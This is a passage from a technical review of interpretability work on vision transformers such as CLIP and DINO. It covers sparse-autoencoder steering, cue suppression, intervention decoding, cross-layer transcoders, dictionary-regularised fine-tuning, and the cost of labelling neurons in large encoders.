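The published formula leaves out the sum over words, but the accompanying explanation requires one. A latent that moves nearly all the probability to one new word scores close to 1, and one that spreads it evenly over *n* new words scores about 1/*n*. Joseph and colleagues counted a latent as steerable if it scored above 0.1, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally likely words. One latent moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". Another spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

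In CLIP's last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 latents (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word. In the deeper layers, typically 10–15% of latents were steerable. The other latents had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands. These latents may still play a role in CLIP. The word list might lack the right word, the latent might only work together with others, or an activation of 150 might produce a vector that does not normally occur in CLIP.

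A similar share of the residual stream's original coordinates was steerable, so the SAE's advantage is that it has more latents than the stream has coordinates. In the last layer, steering a quarter of the latents (roughly 12,000) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the coordinates (192) reached about 50. On average, a coordinate reached about six times as many words as a latent.

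A researcher could also steer the last layer towards a word in an easier way. Only a normalisation step and a linear projection separate that layer from CLIP's final image vector, so the researcher could start from the text vector for "dragon" and work backwards to a direction. Steerability in this layer probably shows mostly how closely the latents' directions match words, and Rao and colleagues used that same match to name the latents. It shows much less about how CLIP arrives at its answer.

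### Removing misleading cues

Joseph and colleagues then tested whether suppressing latents helps CLIP ignore a misleading cue. The tasks were to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without relying on blond hair, and to classify birds in Waterbirds without relying on the background. For each layer, they zeroed the latents whose average activation increased by more than a threshold when the cue was present. They chose the threshold using separate validation images.

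The table shows accuracy on the group of images that CLIP classified worst. Each figure is the best result from any layer. For the selected latents, the table also gives the layer number, from 0 to 11. The relaxed version allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4% during validation.

| Task | No change | Random latents | Selected coordinates | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
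| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 78.9% | 80.6% | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Latents beat both controls on both tasks, which is evidence that the SAE separates these cues better than the original coordinates do. But the gains are limited, especially under the strict rule. The CelebA scores change in steps of 0.56 points, which implies that the worst group had only 180 images. An improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% is then six more correct answers, in the best of nearly 60 combinations of layer and SAE. Even in the best Waterbirds result, CLIP is still wrong on almost two thirds of the worst group.

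Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easiest to remove in early layers, before they mix with other features, while a localised cue such as blond hair is easiest to remove later. The results fit this idea, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

The method also needs labels for the cue, since it compares images with and without blond hair. With the same labels, a researcher could subtract one group's average activation vector from the other's and remove the resulting direction, without training an SAE. Joseph and colleagues didn't test this. Gandelsman and colleagues got a much larger gain on Waterbirds by removing attention heads whose text descriptions mentioned locations, though their CLIP model was larger and had a higher starting accuracy.

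The comparison with an existing method is better for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. Joseph and colleagues set 495 of the last layer's 49,152 latents to zero, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, learns one extra token and places it before each class name in the text prompt. These are the accuracies on three collections of attacked images:

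| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing latents alone beat Defense-Prefix, which uses a single learned token, only on PAINT, and by only one point. On the third collection, combining the two methods gained five points over Defense-Prefix alone.

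### Turning an intervention back into an image

A changed prediction shows that a latent matters without showing what it represents. Suppressing a latent for a bird's wing shape could also turn "blue jay" into another species. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore change a latent and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For patch *p*, with activation vector $h_p$, latent activation $z_{p,k}$ and direction $w_k$, the change is

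$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

This is the earlier formula with the new activation written as a multiple $\gamma$ of the old one. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the latent, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 4 makes it four times as strong. The method changes only the patches where the latent is most active, using enough of them to cover 80% of its total activation. The altered patches then pass through the model's last layer and into the decoder, a separate network that generates images from patch tokens.

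The images that most activated one latent showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the latent might have responded to the tail's position or to birds in flight. Increasing its activation turned the tail in the generated picture bright white, which favours colour as the explanation.

To check whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using two bird datasets, a car dataset, and ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they chose 1,000 latents at random from those that met certain conditions, such as being active mainly on the object rather than the background. For each latent, they found five pairs of new images that were similar overall, but one image in each pair activated the latent strongly and the other much less. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, an explanation of the latent and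 asked it to pick the image with the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Birds and cars, average | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 60.6% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top-activating images | 64.6% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top images and interventions | 66.1% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top and low-activation images | 70.6% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
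| All three kinds of image | 72.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

Text labels did badly on birds and cars, scoring 59% to 63%. The same model had written the labels from the top-activating images, and it did better when it was given those images instead of the labels. With all three kinds of image, the scores on birds and cars rose to between 69% and 75%.

Most of this improvement came from the images with low activation, which need no intervention or decoder. Adding them to the top-activating images raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 points across the eight tests. Adding interventions then raised it by an average of only 1.0 point more. Each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the gain from interventions in any single test is uncertain, but accuracy rose in seven of the eight tests and fell slightly in the other, DINOv3 on ImageNet.

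The extra intervention images helped even less when the explanation had to be a sentence, apparently because the sentence left out the information they added. In a smaller test with 200 latents, labels written from top and low-activation images scored 67.3%, and adding interventions gave 67.1%. When the model was given the images themselves, interventions raised its score from 69.4% to 72.9%.

This benchmark still measures how well an explanation predicts when a latent is active, not whether someone can predict what changing the latent will do. The generated pictures also may not show the latent's effect reliably. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the original model, the latent's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Some of these failures probably come from the decoder, which may fail to draw a change that affects the model or may add something unrelated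 to the change.

The results were better for latents trained on the CLS token. The decoder can't use that token, so the method changes the patches that influence it. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the CLS latent's activation with respect to patch *p*, each patch latent gets the score

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \bigl|z_{p,k}\,(g_p\cdot w_k)\bigr|$$

A patch latent scores highly if it is active in the image and changing it would affect the CLS latent. The method combines the directions of the highest-scoring patch latents and moves the patches along the combined direction. After decoding and re-encoding, the CLS latent moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

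Gu and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways to choose a direction, using 128 CLS latents from DINOv3. Following the gradient had a large effect inside the model, but much of it disappeared when the decoder generated an image. At the larger of two strengths, the gradient raised the latent's activation by 342.5 inside the model but lowered it by 18.5 in the re-encoded image. Combining 128 patch latents raised it by 91.1 inside the model and 31.9 in the re-encoded image. Subtracting the average of low-activation images from the average of high-activation images gave a direction that had almost no effect. The SAE did better than the simpler methods here, although the target was itself an SAE latent.

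In three examples, the scores also show that the same patch latent influenced the CLS latents most. Gu and colleagues identify it as an "Elsewhere" latent, like those that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2.

### Replacing the feedforward networks

Changing one latent at a time doesn't explain how a model computes that latent in the first place. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tried to imitate part of the computation. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, while a transcoder receives the input to a feedforward network and predicts its output through a sparse code. In a cross-layer transcoder, the codes from all layers up to *j* help predict the output of layer *j*:

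$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

Here $z_i$ is the sparse code at layer *i*, and $W^{i\to j}$ holds the directions it contributes to layer *j*. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained these transcoders on two CLIP models, with 128 active latents per token in the TopK version, then replaced the feedforward networks with them and left attention unchanged. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column is for ordinary transcoders, which use only the code from the same layer.

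| Layers replaced | Tokens | Cross-layer | Same layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| All 12 | CLS only | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| Last 2 | All | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Last 5 | All | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Last 9 | All | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| All 12 | All | 68.9% | 70.1% |

The model stays accurate when the transcoders replace only late layers or only the CLS token's computation. Its accuracy falls by more than 11 points when they replace everything, because errors in early layers affect all the later ones. ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, is easier to imitate. With a JumpReLU code, replacing everything lowers its accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%.

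The CLS result would be more informative alongside a simpler baseline, such as replacing each output with its average over many images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last few attention layers have most of the direct effect on CLIP's image vector, so the feedforward outputs on the CLS token may not matter much. With 16 latents per dimension, the cross-layer transcoder also has about 850 million weights, 15 times as many as the feedforward networks it replaces.

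Ordinary transcoders preserve accuracy about as well as cross-layer ones, so the reason to use the cross-layer version is that it shows how much each layer contributes. Chatzoudis and colleagues score each source layer by the share of the reconstruction it accounts for. If two layers contribute (3, 1) and (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Most of the score for patch tokens came from the layer being reconstructed, while the score for the CLS token was spread over many earlier layers.

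They checked these scores by removing contributions to the last layer's output. On ImageNet, removing the highest-scoring source lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four sources gave 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, the two changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts, from 61.3% for the full transcoder to 59.7% and 60.0%. Removing a random source for comparison would make the results easier to interpret.

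Even an accurate score describes the transcoder, and CLIP may work differently. In CLIP, a feedforward network receives only its own layer's input, which already includes information from earlier layers, carried by the residual stream. The transcoder can take that information from an early code or a late one, and its training doesn't show which route CLIP uses. The scores also apply to whole layers, so they don't yet show how one named feature leads to another.

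### Fine-tuning CLIP with a dictionary

Dictionaries could also be useful if they help people train better models. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but can make it worse on unusual versions of the same categories, such as sketches. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to prevent this with a method called SAE-FT. It trains an SAE on the original model's image vectors, freezes it, and adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

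$$\lambda_1\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's vector since fine-tuning began, $\Delta s$ is the change in its *p* latents, and $W_d$ holds the dictionary's directions. The first term penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalises latents that are active now but were inactive for that image in the original model. Strengthening a "ladder" latent that was already active on an image of a fire engine therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating a new latent.

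The table compares SAE-FT with other ways to fine-tune CLIP ViT-B/16. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. StarFT also trains the text encoder and uses text from a language model. The L2 penalty is the squared size of $\Delta r$. The PCA version keeps changes within a fixed set of directions.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
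| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| PCA penalty | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

SAE-FT had the highest average, but the L2 penalty, which uses no dictionary, was within 0.1 points of it. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over such direct penalties marginal. The two methods tied on satellite images. SAE-FT did better on photographs from wildlife cameras, a task on which the original CLIP was very weak. On photographs unlike the training set, it scored 38.1 on a version of the F1-score, compared with 34.7 for L2, although SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs.

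The SAE-FT paper argues that the method's main benefit is a clearer view of what fine-tuning changes. In one example, the original model classified an image of a pirate ship as a schooner, and its most active latent was one for schooners. After SAE-FT, a pirate-ship latent was the most active, the schooner latent was weaker, and the prediction was correct. Across images, 78% of the original active latents stayed active after SAE-FT, compared with 67% under the L2 penalty and 19% after ordinary fine-tuning. SAE-FT's lead over L2 is unsurprising, since its penalty directly discourages new latents.

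The penalty doesn't use the latents' names, so SAE-FT would work equally well if every label were wrong. It might also work with a partly random dictionary like those Korznikov and colleagues tested. Such a dictionary would be a useful baseline for testing whether the learned directions matter.

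## Has automation covered vision models as fast as they grew?

Researchers have tested most vision dictionaries on versions of CLIP and DINO with about 86 million parameters, although much larger image encoders exist. Anyone can check whether automation has kept up with the larger encoders by counting the neurons and labels and adding up the cost, so this question is easier to settle than most disputes about automation.

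### How many neurons there are to label

The number of feedforward neurons in a transformer is the number of layers times the number of hidden units in each. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a Google model with 48 layers of 24,576 hidden units, which gives 1,179,648 neurons. The table uses the same calculation for other image encoders, except GoogLeNet, for which it lists the number of channels.

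| Model | Year | Parameters | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.8 million | about 7,000 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 304 million | 98,304 |
| ViT-e | 2022 | 3.9 billion | 860,160 |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 21.7 billion | 1,179,648 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 2023 | 1.1 billion | 163,840 |
| InternViT-6B | 2023 | 5.9 billion | 614,400 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 17.5 billion | about 1.2 million |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 2025 | 6.7 billion | 327,680 |

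CLIP ViT-L/14 has the standard ViT-L shape, which *Growing to See* (2026) gives as 24 layers of width 1,024, with hidden layers four times as wide. The dimensions of the two DINO models come from *DINOv3* (2025), and those of InternViT from *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024). The neuron count for EVA-CLIP-18B is an estimate. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the image encoder 48 layers of width 5,120, which together with the encoder's parameter count implies about 25,600 hidden units per layer. If the feedforward layers use three weight matrices instead of the usual two, the total neuron count would be closer to 0.8 million.

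From GoogLeNet to ViT-22B, the number of parameters grew about 3,200-fold, but the number of neurons grew only about 170-fold. Much of the growth went into giving each neuron more connections, which doesn't increase the number of labels needed. A feedforward neuron usually has one weight for each number it reads from the residual stream and one for each number it writes back, for a total of 1,536 weights in ViT-Base and 12,288 in ViT-22B.

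The largest encoders with published dimensions also stopped growing. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) tests 18 vision encoders and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares several DINO models, but neither includes a model with more than 7 billion parameters. This is possibly because extra size brings smaller gains on common tests. With a linear classifier on top, ViT-22B reached 89.5% on ImageNet, compared with 89.0% for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The gain was larger on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, where accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.3%.

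Small models can also learn from large ones. Dehghani and colleagues trained a ViT-Base to imitate ViT-22B, and it reached 88.6% on ImageNet. The smaller DINOv3 models learned from the 7-billion-parameter version in a similar way. Many people will use a small copy instead of the original, so base-size models are more important than their size suggests. But a small model can imitate a large one's output without having the same internal features, so labels for the copy don't carry over to the original.

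### What automated analyses have covered

The next table lists some of the largest automated analyses of vision models. They produced different things, so the counts are not directly comparable.

| Year | Analysis | Output | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Network Dissection | Concept matches for 1,376 neurons | AlexNet, five layers |
| 2022 | CLIP-Dissect | Labels for about 3,900 neurons | ResNet-50, five layers |
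| 2024 | Machine Interpretability Score | Scores for over 70 million units, without labels | 835 models |
| 2024 | Daujotas's first SAE | 163,840 latents | CLIP, final output only |
| 2025 | Prisma | About 4 million latents | Base-size CLIP and DINO, all layers |
| 2025 | SAEs on DINOv2 | 491,520 latents | Apparently DINOv2 ViT-g, all layers |

The Prisma row comes from *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit that Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built because vision researchers lacked the shared software that language model researchers already had. It gives access to more than 75 image and video transformers through one interface. Researchers can use it to record activations, change them as the model runs, search for circuits, and train SAEs and transcoders. It also includes small transformers, with one to four layers, for testing ideas before trying them on larger models.

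Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 trained SAEs with 49,152 latents each, or at least 3.9 million latents in total. The number of distinct features is probably smaller. Several SAEs were trained on the same layers of CLIP, but with different training rules or tokens, so many of their latents probably overlap, and many others never activate. In the 12 L1-trained SAEs for CLIP's CLS token, only 42% of latents activate, and in the third layer only 2.5% do.

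The SAEs for patch tokens have the opposite problem, because in ten of CLIP's 12 layers the L1 version uses more active latents per patch than the 768 numbers it reconstructs. The reconstructions still preserve the information needed for classification, at least in DINO. Replacing any one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction gave DINO a classification loss between 1.87 and 2.01, compared with 1.89 for the unmodified model and about 7 when the activations were set to zero.

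Published SAEs are much rarer for vision models above one billion parameters. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports 491,520 latents over all layers of DINOv2, whose original vectors have 61,440 coordinates in total. That total matches ViT-g, which has 40 layers of width 1,536 and 1.1 billion parameters. The study scored each latent on how well it covers a broad category of objects. Of the 491,520 latents, 593 scored above 0.75, compared with six of the same number of random vectors and none of the original coordinates. So SAEs seem to find real structure in a large encoder too, although these latents are only about 0.1% of the dictionary.

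The encoder that Daujotas studied may be larger still. Its output has 1,280 numbers, which fits OpenCLIP-G/14, an encoder with 1.8 billion parameters. But his SAE covers none of the layers that produce that output.

Newer dictionary studies have mostly used small encoders. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses CLIP and DINOv2 models with 86 million parameters. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also uses base-size models, with only 6,144 latents per SAE. It trains five SAEs in each setting, plus partly random ones for comparison, which helps explain the small scale. Repeated runs and controls make the results more trustworthy, but they also multiply the computation needed to study a large model.

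### What a million neurons would cost

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. At that rate, testing a model with a million neurons would cost $3.6 million. The group's later paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), gives a figure of about a billion dollars for 70 million units. That is about $14 per unit, or $14 million for the million-neuron model.

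The table compares the lower figure with the cost of other work on a million neurons, assuming a graphics processor costs $2 an hour.

| Work | Cost per neuron | Cost for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with CLIP-Dissect | 0.06 seconds | about $33 |
| Labelling with Describe-and-Dissect | 39 seconds | about $22,000 |
| Scoring a label with a language model | $0.01 to $0.04 | $9,000 to $36,000 |
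| Descriptions from three crowd workers | $0.24 | $240,000 |
| Crowd check of a label across many activation levels | $0.72 | $720,000 |
| Labelling with MAIA | $1.16 | $1.2 million |
| Testing readability on people | $3.60 | $3.6 million |

These figures are rough. The times and MAIA's price come from much smaller models, and larger ones take longer to run. The scoring prices come from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which studies language models. It estimates the cost per 100,000 features at $931 with its own cheapest settings and $3,600 for an existing method that uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Images could cost more to score than the short texts it used. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), though, a system called Delphi cut the cost of scoring about 150-fold compared with OpenAI's original method.

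MAIA's automated descriptions cost almost five times as much per neuron as paying the three crowd workers who described each neuron for MILAN's training data. MAIA runs experiments that those workers couldn't, but crowd workers are cheaper for someone who only wants a description of the top-activating images.

Estimating how readable a model's neurons are on average doesn't require testing all of them. Colin and colleagues collected human judgments of 80 DINOv2 neurons and calculated how well smaller samples would reproduce the overall score of 0.556. Samples of 60 neurons were typically within 0.006 of it, and samples of 30 within 0.014. The error relative to the whole model is larger, because a sample of 60 includes most of the 80 neurons. Even so, a useful estimate would cost a few hundred dollars at $3.60 per neuron. Testing more neurons also improved the estimate more than collecting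 many answers about a few. Testing every neuron is only necessary for finding particular ones, such as the few that respond to watermarks.

Training dictionaries is harder to scale than labelling neurons. An SAE for vectors of width *d* with expansion factor *E* has about $2Ed^2$ weights, because the encoder and decoder each connect *d* numbers to *Ed* latents. DINOv3's largest model is 5.3 times as wide as a base-size ViT and has 3.3 times as many layers. With the same expansion factor and number of training images, training SAEs for all its layers would take about 95 times as much computation as for all the layers of the base-size ViT.

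*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports training times of 12 to 14 hours on one consumer graphics card for a base-size encoder. Training for 95 times as long would be too much for someone with a single card, but DINOv3's developers, who trained the model on 256 processors, could easily do it. Limited compute therefore only partly explains why published dictionaries cover so few large encoders.

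These numbers give several reasons for optimism. The number of neurons grew about 170-fold in nine years, while labelling, once done carefully by hand, now runs at about 17 neurons a second. One processor could give every neuron in a model the size of ViT-22B a rough label in about a day, plus the time to run the model on the probing set. The largest open encoders have also stopped growing, which gives researchers time to catch up.

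This is a good argument that labelling could keep pace with model growth, but most published labelling studies use ResNets and base-size transformers.

### What still takes people

One reason for doubt is that the largest encoders are much bigger than the ones researchers have studied. ViT-22B has about 250 times as many parameters as the base-size models in Prisma, and about 20 times as many as the DINOv2 model with SAEs at every layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what models can do and what people understand about them the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

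Labels and scores take little computation because one run of the model on an image gives every neuron's activation. Steering requires a separate run for each neuron and each image. ViT-22B has 32 times as many neurons as a ViT-Base, and each run takes roughly 250 times as much computation, so steering every neuron would take about 8,000 times as much. Even on a base-size CLIP, Joseph and colleagues lacked the computing power to steer all 49,152 latents in one layer, so they tested 12,000. Gradient-based estimates are faster, but researchers still have to check that they agree with real interventions.

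Circuits are even harder. Two neighbouring layers of ViT-22B have 24,576², or about 604 million, possible pairs of neurons between them. A program can search these pairs for strong connections, and Prisma includes tools to do this on smaller models. But a list of strong connections doesn't explain what they compute. The case for curve detectors in InceptionV1 took seven separate arguments about a single family of neurons.

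Someone also has to read the labels and decide which ones matter. At ten seconds each, reading a million labels would take about 2,800 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Search tools such as SemanticLens avoid most of this reading, but a person has to tell them what to look for. A language model could draft a list of features that ought to matter, but for a skin cancer classifier, a doctor should still judge whether red skin is a legitimate clue or a distraction.

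Automation has removed only part of the work, but the low coverage of large encoders isn't good evidence that dictionaries fail on them. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs had reached language models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, so the method can handle models of this size. The results from DINOv2 ViT-g are also encouraging. Researchers may have had little reason to train dictionaries on larger vision models while the results from small ones were still in dispute.

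### What outsiders cannot inspect

These counts exclude the vision components of closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Customers can send these models images, but they can't record activations, train an SAE on them or change a neuron. The companies generally don't publish the size of the vision components, so the largest vision encoder in use may be bigger than any in the first table.

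Laboratories can study their own models. Anthropic reported in 2024 that dictionaries trained only on text for Claude 3 Sonnet contained latents that also responded to images, including a Golden Gate Bridge latent that responded to photographs of the bridge. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and the latents came from a middle layer, where images and text share the same residual stream, so they reveal little about the earlier steps that turn pixels into something the model can use.

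ViT-22B's weights were not public in 2023 either, although Google had published its architecture. *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* (2025) rebuilt the design with at most 86 million parameters. The small version was unstable, and training it required several changes. Studying it helps explain how the architecture behaves, but can't show which features the original learned from about 4 billion images.
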